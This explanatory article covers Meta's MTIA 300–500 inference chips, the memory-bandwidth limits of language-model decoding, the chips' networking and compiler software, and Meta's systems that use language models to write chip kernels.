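# Meta's MTIA chips and the move to custom inference chips at Google, Amazon and Microsoft in 2026

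## How chips run AI models, and why memory speed matters

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of AI chips that Meta develops with the chip company Broadcom for its own data centers. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years*, a Meta post of March 11, 2026, introduced four generations: the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. Meta designed the 450 and 500 primarily for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs such as answers or rankings. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also designed chips for inference. All four companies are hyperscalers, meaning they run data centers at the largest scale, and all still buy AI chips from Nvidia, the dominant seller.

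An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A custom chip here means an accelerator designed by or for one company around its own workloads, whereas Nvidia designs its accelerators for the general market. Whether a custom chip is worth building depends a good deal on how a model uses the hardware. For language models, a major factor is how fast the chip can read its own memory.

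### Prefill and decode

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns input into output. During training, the system runs batches of text through the model, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it and adjusts the weights accordingly. This typically takes weeks on a great many chips. Inference runs the model without changing the weights, and it happens with every request, usually while somebody waits. Ma and Patterson (2026), of Google, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of inference determines whether AI services are economically viable.

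Suppose a user pastes in a long memo and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip then runs all the prompt's tokens through the model together, a stage called prefill. It uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so it does a lot of arithmetic per byte, and its arithmetic speed usually limits the speed of this stage. Arithmetic speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, and a petaflops (PFLOPS) is a million billion of them.

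During prefill, the chip also stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer of the model. The model uses them to refer back to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. This store is called the KV cache, and without it the chip would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

Decode, the stage that writes the answer, produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights and the user's KV cache, and when it serves a single user, it uses each weight only once per read. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, reports that the language model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and decode speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of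 data a chip can read from memory each second. Meta makes the same point about the MTIA 450, calling memory bandwidth the most important factor in generative inference.

There are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), which models separate chips for prefill and decode, finds that very short prompts reuse each weight too little to keep the arithmetic units busy, and that very long ones put more pressure on memory. Still, the two stages differ enough that operators often run them on different servers. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon now pairs two kinds of chip for this purpose.

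### HBM, SRAM and cheaper memory

A chip's fastest large memory is SRAM, which is on the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so chips have little of it. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MTIA 2i, the chip that preceded the 2026 generations, has 256 MB of shared SRAM with a bandwidth of 2.7 TB/s. A mid-sized language model needs a hundred times as much memory.

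High-bandwidth memory (HBM) fills the gap. It consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor, and on most large accelerators it holds the weights and the KV caches. Ma and Patterson list about 1.25 TB/s per stack for HBM3E, the 2023 version, and about 2 TB/s for HBM4, new in 2026. A large accelerator has about eight stacks. LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, is cheaper and slower than HBM. On the MTIA 2i, it delivers only 204.8 GB/s, a thirteenth of the SRAM's bandwidth.

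HBM bandwidth has grown more slowly than processor speed. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth also rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025. According to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, while an arithmetic operation takes a few picojoules. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed since.

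Avoiding HBM altogether is hard. The startups Cerebras and Groq both built chips that relied on SRAM alone. Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon became too large for them, so both companies had to add external memory.

### A worked example

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 50 billion parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, its weights occupy 25 GB. A chip that reads 10 TB/s needs 2.5 milliseconds to read them once, so it can generate at most 400 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic.

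The same calculation explains why Llama2-7B, a small Meta language model, generated tokens too slowly on the MTIA 2i when Coburn and colleagues tested it. Prefill met its target of 600 milliseconds to the first token, but decode missed its target of 60 milliseconds for each later token. The model's weights take up 13.4 GB at 16 bits, and reading them at 204.8 GB/s takes about 65 milliseconds, before the chip reads any KV cache. Meta's engineers also attributed the miss to LPDDR bandwidth.

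Serving several users at once helps a great deal. In batching, the chip reads a weight once and applies it to the current token of every user in the batch, so the cost of the read is shared. This goes on until arithmetic runs out. Each parameter costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token in the example costs 100 billion operations. The time for arithmetic grows with each added user while the time for reading weights stays put, and the two are equal when

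users = FLOPS × bytes per parameter ÷ (2 × bandwidth in bytes per second).

At half a byte per parameter, this becomes FLOPS ÷ (4 × bandwidth). With 12 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic and 10 TB/s, the crossover is at 300 users, and the chip would then produce 120,000 tokens a second in total. The crossover doesn't depend on the size of the model, and it depends very little on the age of the chip. In *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, kipply (2022) calculated a crossover of 208 for Nvidia's A100 at 16 bits. For the much newer B200, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 8 TB/s and 9 PFLOPS at 4 bits, which puts the crossover at about 280.

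The example is too kind to the chip in one important way, because users share the weights but not their KV caches. The chip has to read each user's cache separately at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that a user of Llama 3 70B, a larger Meta model, has a cache of 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens of conversation and 42.9 GB after about 128,000. If the example model had caches of that size, its speeds would look like this:

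| Users | KV cache per user | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ignored | 25 GB | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | ignored | 25 GB | 400 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 GB | 155 GB | 65 | 6,500 |
| 1 | 42.9 GB | 68 GB | 147 | 147 |

With caches this large, the crossover at 300 users never happens. The arithmetic for each additional user takes about 8 microseconds. The chip can read 83 MB in that time, but a conversation's cache exceeds 83 MB after about 250 tokens. At 1.3 GB each, 300 users would also need 390 GB for their caches alone, more than the 268 GB of usable HBM that SemiAnalysis lists for Nvidia's B300. Shorter conversations and smaller caches change the result. In *SPAD*'s modeling, arithmetic did limit decode at large batch sizes, enough that its proposed decode chip fell behind a modeled Nvidia H100 at a batch size of 256.

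Model designers have been shrinking the cache for this reason. For 4,000 tokens, GPT-3, from 2020, would need 19.3 GB, while Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 GB. Llama needs less mainly because groups of its attention heads (the parts of the model that look back at earlier tokens) share keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values further.

Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the calculation. They send each token to a few "experts" out of many, so they use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. This makes serving one user faster, since the chip reads only 6.5 GB per token at 4 bits and could reach about 1,550 tokens a second. In a batch, however, different users' tokens go to different experts. As the batch grows, the chip soon reads nearly all 23 GB at every step, while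 still doing only 12.9 billion parameters' worth of arithmetic per token. The crossover on the example chip moves from 300 users to nearly 1,100. *Transformer Inference*, a set of study notes on Google's guide to the subject, gives the general rule that the batch has to grow by the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. All the experts must also stay in memory, even when they are not being used.

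Tests on real hardware show the same trade-off between users and speed, so a figure for tokens per second means little without the number of users. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026. As the number of requests running at once rose from five to 1,536, the speed for each user fell from 160.9 tokens a second to 31.9, while total output rose from 804 tokens a second to 48,929.

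### Smaller numbers, more chips

Storing each number in fewer bits eases the memory limit. Models traditionally used 16 bits per number. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 8 and 4 bits, and MX8 and MX4 are variants in which a small block of numbers shares a scaling factor, which preserves more of the range. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the data the chip must read, which doubles the ceiling on decode speed. Chips with suitable circuits also do more 4-bit than 8-bit operations per second, so petaflops figures for different chips are comparable only when they use the same format.

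Using fewer bits reduces accuracy, since 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Patel and Singh describe methods that store a model's weights in three or four bits with minimal loss. The model's intermediate results are harder to store this way, because in larger models a few of them are around a hundred times bigger than the rest, and a scale wide enough to include them is too coarse for the others. The speed gain can also be smaller than expected. On the MTIA 2i, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, but Coburn and colleagues found that converting the numbers back and forth cut the advantage to about 1.6 times on large layers. Most of Meta's recommendation models stayed at 16 bits.

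Another way is to use more chips. If eight of the example's chips each hold an eighth of the weights, they read their shares at the same time, and the ceiling for one user rises from 400 tokens a second to 3,200. The real gain is smaller because the chips have to exchange partial results repeatedly for every token. Ma and Patterson point out that these messages are small and frequent, so the link's delay matters more than its bandwidth.

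A scale-up domain is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one model as a single machine. Slower "scale-out" links connect these groups. Meta (2026) reports that the MTIA 300 communicates at up to 1 TB/s within a rack and at 200 GB/s across racks. A bigger domain can hold a bigger model, or more users' caches, before traffic has to use the slower links. Domain size matters particularly for mixture-of-experts models, because their experts are often on different chips.

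Designers also divide the chip itself into chiplets, small pieces of silicon combined in one package, for example two for computing and two for networking. Meta argues that chiplets speed up development because it can replace one and keep the rest, and can have each made on the manufacturing process that suits it best.

### What the output costs

Hyperscalers judge chips by total cost of ownership, the full cost of buying and running a chip, including power, cooling, networking and upkeep. Dividing a chip's output by that cost gives performance per dollar. Tom's Hardware, writing about the InferenceMax benchmark, uses the inverse, dollars per million tokens.

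At a hypothetical $5 an hour, including all expenses, the example chip produces 1.44 million tokens an hour when it serves one user at 400 tokens a second, which costs about $3.50 per million tokens. When it serves 100 users, each with a 1.3 GB cache, it produces about 23 million tokens an hour at roughly 22 cents per million, but each user waits six times as long for every token. Operators choose a balance between speed for each user and cost per token, and chips can rank differently depending on that choice. A slower chip may also cost less per token if it is cheap enough to buy and run.

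### GPUs, CUDA and what a custom chip gives up

Nvidia's first graphics processing units (GPUs) drew images, which involves doing the same simple calculation on many points at once. Chips built for this turned out to suit neural networks too. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how each Nvidia generation since 2017 has added more circuits for AI. GPUs are still general-purpose chips, and *AI Chip Architectures* (Peake) lists training, inference, graphics and scientific simulation among the jobs that one GPU can do.

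Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform that includes a way to write code for thousands of parallel threads, along with compilers and libraries. The first chip to support it dates from 2006. Nvidia has kept the programming model steady across chip generations since then, and the code and expertise built up around it are a large part of what a customer buys.

A custom chip can leave out whatever its owner does not need, but the owner then has less protection if it misjudges its future needs. Meta says that hardware often reaches production two years after the design work, by which time the workloads may have changed. Meta designed the MTIA 2i before ChatGPT set off the boom in language models, and the chip cannot serve them fast enough. A specialized chip can still run some new workloads, though. After freezing the MTIA 2i's design, Meta developed two new families of recommendation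 model, DHEN and HSTU, and the chip ran both once engineers had found indirect ways to use its circuits.

Software is the more persistent problem. Coburn and colleagues could tune by hand the few models that use most of Meta's capacity, but not the many smaller ones, and they concede that GPUs have more mature software. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a Meta paper on using language models to write low-level chip code, notes that public training data covers CUDA widely but MTIA's programming model hardly at all, so Meta had to supply the documentation itself. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) adds that programming is even harder when a company runs its own chips alongside purchased ones.

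### Ranking and recommendation models

Meta built its earlier chips for a different workload, the ranking and recommendation models that choose which posts, videos and ads to show. Coburn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models made up most of Meta's inference. They work in stages, with one model narrowing down about a million candidates, another ranking about 10,000 of them, and a last one ordering the top 100.

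A model for that last step takes up 100 to 300 GB but needs only 0.2 to 2 billion operations per candidate, compared with 100 billion per token for the language model in the example. About 90% of its size is embeddings, large tables that hold a row of numbers for each post ID or similar item. Each request reads only some of the rows, scattered across the table. The remaining layers are small, and the chip uses them repeatedly. With careful tuning, Meta served more than 95% of the memory accesses in those layers, and 40 to 60% of the table lookups, from SRAM. This allowed the MTIA 2i to use cheap LPDDR instead of HBM.

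Meta's recommendations also rely on many moderate-size models, which *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), another Meta paper, contrasts with the single giant model that a language-model developer trains. The recommendation models vary widely in their demands, and traffic rises and falls, so a large chip often sits partly idle where several small ones would not.

Recommendation and language-model workloads are growing more alike. HSTU, a recommendation model, treats a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. Its ranking version needs 2 TB of memory and 80 billion operations per request.

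## Meta's MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500

On March 11, 2026, Meta said it would develop and deploy four new chips within two years. It also renamed its two older chips, so the MTIA 2i is now the MTIA 200. That chip used 90 watts and ran only ranking and recommendation models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026). The MTIA 500 will use up to 1,700 watts, and Meta intends it mainly for generative AI. Only the MTIA 300 was in production when Meta made the announcement, and the MTIA 450 and 500 were due in 2027.

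The table combines chiplet layouts from Meta with figures from the Tom's Hardware article *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. BF16 is a 16-bit number format. The SoC chiplet connects the chip to its host server.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training recommendation models | General | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
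| Compute chiplets | 1 | 2 | No change announced | 4 smaller ones |
| Other chiplets | 2 network | 2 network, 1 SoC | No change announced | 2 network, 1 SoC |
| Module power (W) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, MX4 (PFLOPS) | None | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, FP8/MX8 (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
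| 16-bit arithmetic, BF16 (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

The FLOPS are peak rates, which real models seldom reach. Some figures have changed slightly since March. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Meta gave the MTIA 400's bandwidth as 9.4 TB/s at the Hot Chips conference in August.

### The processing element

The MTIA 300's compute chiplet is a 12-by-6 grid of processing elements (PEs), small processors that share the work. It also has spare PEs, so a chiplet with a manufacturing flaw in one PE can still be usable.

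Most of a PE consists of circuits that do one job each. A dot product engine multiplies matrices. A special function unit applies functions to individual numbers, and a reduction engine adds up partial results and passes them to neighboring PEs. A DMA (direct memory access) engine moves blocks of data in and out of the PE's small local memory. Two general-purpose cores, based on the open RISC-V design, issue commands to these circuits and do the work the circuits can't.

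*Triton for MTIA* explains how such a PE works on the older MTIA 2i, which has much the same parts. To multiply two matrices, a core queues up commands without waiting for each to finish. The DMA engine loads a block of numbers into a circular buffer, a section of local memory that it fills and refills in order. The dot product engine starts on the block once enough of it has arrived, while the DMA engine loads the next one. The buffer has a read pointer and a write pointer, and a command that would read past the write pointer has to wait.

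A GPU gets a similar overlap by running thousands of threads. When one group of threads is waiting for memory, the hardware switches to another. On MTIA, the software must arrange the overlap. It must also fit the work into each PE, which on the MTIA 2i has only 384 KB of local memory and 15 circular buffers. Largely for these reasons, code written for GPUs needs a new compiler to run well on Meta's chips.

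### The MTIA 300's built-in network

Embedding tables can hold more than 99% of a recommendation model's parameters, and Meta spreads these tables over hundreds of chips for training. The chips therefore exchange data constantly, mostly in "collectives", operations that involve a whole group of chips. In an AllReduce, for example, every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. In an AllToAll, each chip sends a different piece of data to each of the others.

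Meta put the network interface controllers (NICs) inside the chip package. An accelerator usually connects to a separate NIC over PCIe, the standard link between parts of a server. The MTIA 300 has two network chiplets with six NICs each, and each NIC carries 100 GB/s, for a total of 1.2 TB/s.

*HCCL* (Bland, Antunes et al., 2026), a paper on Meta's communication software, reports that Meta uses ten of the twelve NICs for now. Eight connect a chip to the 15 others in its rack, two connect it to other racks, and two are in reserve. The 1 TB/s that Meta quotes for traffic within a rack is the capacity of all ten. Tests in the paper reached up to 940 GB/s within a rack. This is more than the eight rack links can carry, so some of the traffic must have used the two that connect to other racks. All the NICs use Ethernet, and Meta can change the split by connecting them to different switches.

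The NICs are so close that the MTIA 300's processor can also write requests straight into them, and each write doubles as the signal to act. Normally, a processor writes a request into memory and then signals the NIC ("rings the doorbell"), which must fetch the request before acting on it. Meta says the direct write saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation. This requires the NIC to store all pending requests in its own limited memory, but Bland and colleagues say their workloads stay well below the limit.

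Sixteen message engines at the edges of the chip run collective operations. Each contains a RISC-V core, an interface to the NICs and a circuit that adds numbers near the memory that holds them. For an AllReduce, the host server prepares the full list of sends, receives and additions, and their dependencies, in advance. The message engines then carry out these steps without help from the host or the PEs.

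Nvidia's communication library, by contrast, runs collectives on the same GPU units that do the model's arithmetic, and Meta says this can slow the arithmetic by more than 20%. To measure the slowdown on the MTIA 300, Bland and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication on 16 chips alongside 100 consecutive collectives, and the multiplication slowed by about 0.5%. On a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, Meta found that 40 MTIA 300s spent 3.9 times less time communicating than an equivalent GPU cluster. That figure doesn't measure the speed of training as a whole.

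The advantage is also limited to large messages, which make up most of the traffic in recommendation training. Nvidia's H100 still tends to be faster with small messages, which matter more in language-model inference. If a model with 80 layers is split across several chips and needs two AllReduces per layer, the AllReduces add almost a millisecond to the time each token takes, even at 6 microseconds each.

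In work aimed at later MTIA chips, Bland and colleagues let the PEs send requests directly to the NICs, bypassing the scheduling steps that a message engine needs. This brought the latency of both AllReduce and AllToAll below 6 microseconds within a rack. Most of the remaining latency comes from the network itself.

In mixture-of-experts models, the amount of data the chip must send to each destination depends on which expert it chooses for each token. The software would normally wait for that choice before preparing the exchange. HCCL instead prepares the exchange in advance with the sizes left blank, and the PEs fill them in and start it. In one trace, an exchange took 123 microseconds, but 92 of these were spent waiting for computation that had to happen anyway.

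### The MTIA 400 and its 72-chip rack

The MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets side by side, each with an 8-by-6 grid of PEs plus a spare row, for a total of 96 working PEs. According to ServeTheHome, the package also has eight stacks of HBM3E along the sides, two network chiplets at the bottom and the SoC chiplet at the top. The MTIA 400 has only a third more working PEs than the MTIA 300 but does 8-bit arithmetic five times as fast, so much of the gain must come from the PEs themselves. Meta did enlarge their multiplication circuits.

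The MTIA 400 is also Meta's first chip with 4-bit arithmetic. The MX formats scale numbers in blocks, so one unusually large number reduces precision only within its own block. Meta added an 8-bit variant for training that uses blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. Meta also kept support for recommendation models, with caches that hold the most-used rows of the embedding tables close to the chip.

A tray holds four MTIA 400s, and 18 trays form a scale-up domain of 72 chips. The domain has about 20.7 TB of HBM, compared with 3.5 TB in the MTIA 300's 16-chip domain. Each chip has 1.2 TB/s of Ethernet bandwidth within the domain. For traffic to other racks, Meta went back to the more conventional arrangement of sending it through a PCIe switch.

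The rack can use air-assisted liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat away from the chips, and fans then cool the liquid. Meta says this lets it install the racks quickly in older data centers. In buildings that have their own liquid cooling, the rack can use that system instead.

### Attention and number formats in the MTIA 450

The largest change from the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 450 is in HBM bandwidth, which doubles to 18.4 TB/s with no increase in capacity. Ma and Patterson list HBM4 at 2 TB/s per stack. Eight such stacks would provide 16 TB/s, so the MTIA 450 needs either faster stacks or more of them.

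Meta also added circuits for attention. In this step, the chip compares the current token with the key of every earlier one, which gives each earlier token a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens.

The chip then uses these weights to average the tokens' values. The dot product engine does the comparing and averaging very fast because both are matrix multiplications, but the exponentials aren't, so it doesn't speed them up. FlashAttention, a widely used method, works through the tokens in blocks so that the scores never have to leave on-chip memory, but it still has to compute every exponential. When a new chip speeds up only the multiplications, softmax takes up a larger share of the time. Meta says that softmax and FlashAttention are bottlenecks that the new circuits relieve,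 and that the circuits also help the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It hasn't explained how the circuits work.

The MTIA 450 also gains more speed from 4-bit arithmetic than the MTIA 400 does. On the MTIA 400, each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, from 3 PFLOPS at 16 bits to 6 at 8 bits and 12 at 4 bits. On the MTIA 450, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, but going from 8 to 4 triples it, so 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit.

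The chip can also combine different low-precision formats in one calculation, such as one for weights and another for intermediate results, without the software conversions that slowed the MTIA 2i. Meta has designed its own number formats too, and says they preserve a model's output quality and take up very little chip area. The March post doesn't include their layout or any accuracy results, so there is no way yet to judge how many models can use the 4-bit speed.

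### Four compute chiplets in the MTIA 500

The MTIA 500 splits its computing across four smaller chiplets in a 2×2 grid, surrounded by HBM, two network chiplets and an SoC chiplet. Smaller chiplets generally waste less silicon, because each manufacturing defect ruins a smaller piece, but more data has to cross between them. Meta describes the layout only as a further step toward modular design.

The MTIA 500 has 50% more memory bandwidth than the MTIA 450 and 43% more 4-bit throughput. The 512 GB version has 78% more memory (Meta rounds this to 80%), and the 384 GB version has a third more. Meta also promises more attention circuits and number formats, but gives no details.

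### What the headline figures measure

Meta says that FLOPS increase 25-fold from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, from 1.2 to 30 PFLOPS. It states that this compares MX8 on the first chip with MX4 on the second. Part of the increase therefore comes from the switch to 4-bit numbers, which does not help a model that needs 8 bits. At 8 bits on both chips, the increase is about 8-fold, from 1.2 to 10 PFLOPS. The increase at 16 bits is also about 8-fold.

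The MTIA 500 also uses more than twice as much power as the MTIA 300. It performs about four times as many 8-bit operations per watt, and nearly all of that gain came with the MTIA 400. HBM bandwidth per watt hardly changed between the MTIA 300 and 400, then more than doubled by the MTIA 500. Meta's other headline figure, a 4.5-fold rise in HBM bandwidth, does not need to be adjusted for number formats.

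The crossover formula in the previous section offers another way to look at the design. It gives the number of users at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The last row of the table uses the example model, with 100 users who each have a 1.3 GB cache.

| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover at 4 bits | 326 users | 285 users | 272 users |
| Crossover at 8 bits | 326 users | 190 users | 181 users |
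| Example model, tokens/s per user | 59 | 119 | 178 |

The crossover falls because bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic throughput. From the MTIA 400 to the 500, bandwidth tripled, 4-bit throughput rose 2.5-fold, and 8-bit and 16-bit throughput rose by only two thirds. Meta evidently gave priority to decode. The increase in 4-bit throughput also helps with prefill and large batches, while the higher precisions that training relies on gained much less.

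In the example, memory bandwidth is still the limit. One hundred users are far below the crossover, and their caches make up most of the data the chip reads, so speed rises in proportion to bandwidth. The MTIA 400 and 450 can each hold the model and about 200 such caches, so the 450 serves the same number of people twice as fast. The MTIA 500 could hold 276 to 374 caches, depending on the version.

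### Six months, inference first, standard software

The first of Meta's three strategic principles is to release a new chip about every six months, which Meta contrasts with one to two years for the industry as a whole. Hardware still takes about two years to go from design to production, so some of the work on successive chips has to overlap. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026) argues that smaller, more frequent updates shorten the wait between a change in AI models and the first chip that supports it. If a new attention method becomes popular, for example, Meta can add circuits for it to the next chip rather than wait for a complete redesign.

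Meta's schedule is plausible because the company reuses chiplets where it can, and the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all use the same chassis, rack and network. But data centers will need more power and cooling for the newer chips. Seventy-two MTIA 400 modules use up to 86 kilowatts, and 72 MTIA 500 modules use up to 122. ServeTheHome reports that Meta wants to go beyond 72 chips per domain with the MTIA 500, which may be hard without changing the network.

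The second principle is "inference first". Meta argues that chipmakers design mainstream GPUs for the most demanding job, training the largest models, and then sell them for inference, where they are often less cost-effective. Meta treats training as a secondary use for the MTIA 450 and 500, and the slow growth in their 16-bit performance supports this. That slow growth also makes the chips riskier than GPUs, because Meta may need more training capacity than it expects.

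The third is to build on software and hardware standards that engineers already use, including PyTorch, vLLM, Triton and the Open Compute Project's standards for racks. PyTorch, which originated at Meta, is the most widely used framework for writing AI models. vLLM serves language models to users, and Triton is a language for writing low-level chip code. Meta wants engineers to be able to move a model from a GPU to MTIA without rewriting it.

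### How a model reaches the chip

A PyTorch model is a Python program that calls operators such as matrix multiplication. Every operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular kind of chip. In eager mode, PyTorch runs each operator as the program reaches it. In graph mode, it first records the operators as a graph so that compilers can optimize the whole sequence.

A model might normalize a layer's output and then apply a sigmoid, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. If these steps run as two separate kernels, the first writes its results to memory and the second reads them back. TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, fuses them into one kernel, written in Triton, that keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

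Meta's own Triton compiler takes over from there. It is based on MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, and translates the kernel in stages:

- It checks which memory accesses follow a regular pattern. The DMA engine can handle only those, and the slower RISC-V cores do the rest.
- It assigns each calculation to a specialized circuit if one supports it, and otherwise to a RISC-V core.
- It divides the PE's local memory into circular buffers and works out when to move their pointers.
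- It passes the result to Clang, a standard compiler, which produces the machine code.

Meta once tried its own language, KNYFE, which exposed the buffers and DMA engine directly. KNYFE kernels ran as fast as expert-written code, but the unfamiliar syntax put off all but the most experienced programmers, and Meta abandoned the language for Triton.

*Triton for MTIA* reports that the present system's Triton kernels for matrix multiplication reached over 80% of the MTIA 2i's theoretical limit, on a par with code that experts had tuned by hand. When Meta trained a recommendation model, automatically generated kernels ran 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced. The model as a whole sped up by only 4%, because most of its time was spent on other work. Meta now uses Triton kernels in about 60 types of production model, where they account for half of the layers.

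According to the March post, models need no MTIA-specific rewrites. This is broadly true of models built from standard PyTorch operators, but many models also include kernels handwritten for GPUs. Meta's engineers moved 16 such Triton kernels to the MTIA 2i, and 11 worked well enough without rewriting. Three others needed only small changes to how they calculated memory addresses or mixed number formats. The most complex ones needed new optimizations specific to MTIA.

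Some kernels also had hidden faults. When a kernel loads data from beyond the edge of a table, certain GPUs fill in zeros, but MTIA leaves whatever was already in memory. Kernels that depended on the zeros therefore gave wrong results on MTIA. The corrected versions ran on both kinds of chip.

For language models, vLLM runs on top of this stack. It groups users' requests into batches and can run prefill and decode on separate machines. Meta wrote a plugin that replaces important operators, including FlashAttention, with MTIA kernels and leaves the rest of vLLM unchanged.

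### Kernels written by AI

A new chip every six months strains this system because each one may need its kernels retuned or rewritten. *KernelEvolve* estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimize a kernel for one platform, and Meta needs thousands of variants. Missing kernels are a bigger problem than slow ones. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operators to prepare their input data, and if the chip lacks one, a separate group of CPU servers may have to do the preparation. For one production model, using separate servers added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay, out of a total budget of less than 100 milliseconds.

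KernelEvolve is Meta's system for writing fast kernels with language models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own. It uses a search in which a model writes a kernel and the system tests it, measures its speed and records what slowed it down. Each kernel's score is the running time of PyTorch's version divided by that of the new kernel, or zero if the output is wrong. The system then picks promising kernels and prompts a model to improve them, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

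The kernels passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test set. They were also correct for 160 PyTorch operators on each of three platforms. Across Meta's own workloads, they ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's versions, with the largest gain on MTIA for a step in training called RMSNorm. Meta says the work took hours and would have taken experts weeks.

A kernel is only a small part of a model, so the effect on whole models is smaller. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, an April post by Meta (2026) reports more than 25% higher training throughput for a model on MTIA chips and more than 60% higher inference throughput for an advertising model on Nvidia GPUs. AI-written kernels make custom chips easier to adopt, but Nvidia's chips benefit from them too.

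Meta built another system, TritorX, to generate correct kernels for as many operators as possible, without optimizing them for speed. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*. A language model writes a first attempt from the operator's documentation and three sample kernels. An automatic checker looks for invalid code and for cheating, such as calling an existing PyTorch function instead of implementing the operator. The kernel then runs on a real MTIA chip, and the system compares its output with a CPU's. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to 15 times per session.

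After several runs with different language models and settings, TritorX had produced correct kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%. The kernels passed more than 20,000 tests in total. The team had excluded operators that MTIA can't support or that were impractical to test from an original list of 629, of which TritorX covered about 76%. A single run with the standard settings produced correct kernels for 55% of operators with one language model and 72% with another. Results were weakest for the operators most specific to deep learning, at 64 to 71% depending on the language model, and reached 96% for those that only rearrange data.

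In tests on four complete models with realistic inputs, TritorX produced 80% to 87% of the kernels each model needed. Engineers would still have to write the rest, because a single missing operator can keep a model off the chip.

TritorX can also generate kernels before a chip exists. Hammond and colleagues ran it once on a simulator of a future MTIA generation, and it produced correct kernels for 73.1% of the operators. They reported the compiler failures and missing features it encountered to Meta's compiler and chip engineers. Such runs are meant to find these problems before the design goes to manufacturing.

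## What Meta has deployed and what it still buys

Meta has announced six MTIA chips, but only two are clearly used in production in large numbers or for important jobs. The MTIA 200 runs ranking and recommendation models, and the MTIA 300 trains them. The chips for generative AI come later on the roadmap. Until they arrive, Meta relies on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and, more recently, on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

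| Chip | Code name | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | – | Recommendation inference | Presented in 2023, little used |
| MTIA 200 | – | Recommendation inference | In service |
| MTIA 300 | – | Recommendation training | In service |
| MTIA 400 | Iris (by elimination) | General | Manufacture due from September 2026, start unconfirmed |
| MTIA 450 | Arke | Generative AI inference | First samples in September 2026, data centers in first half of 2027 |
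| MTIA 500 | Astrid | Generative AI inference | Data centers by end of 2027 |

### An abandoned rollout and the MTIA 100

*Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta gave up on deploying an early in-house chip in 2022 after the chip missed internal targets. Meta ordered Nvidia GPUs instead and redesigned several data centers to suit them.

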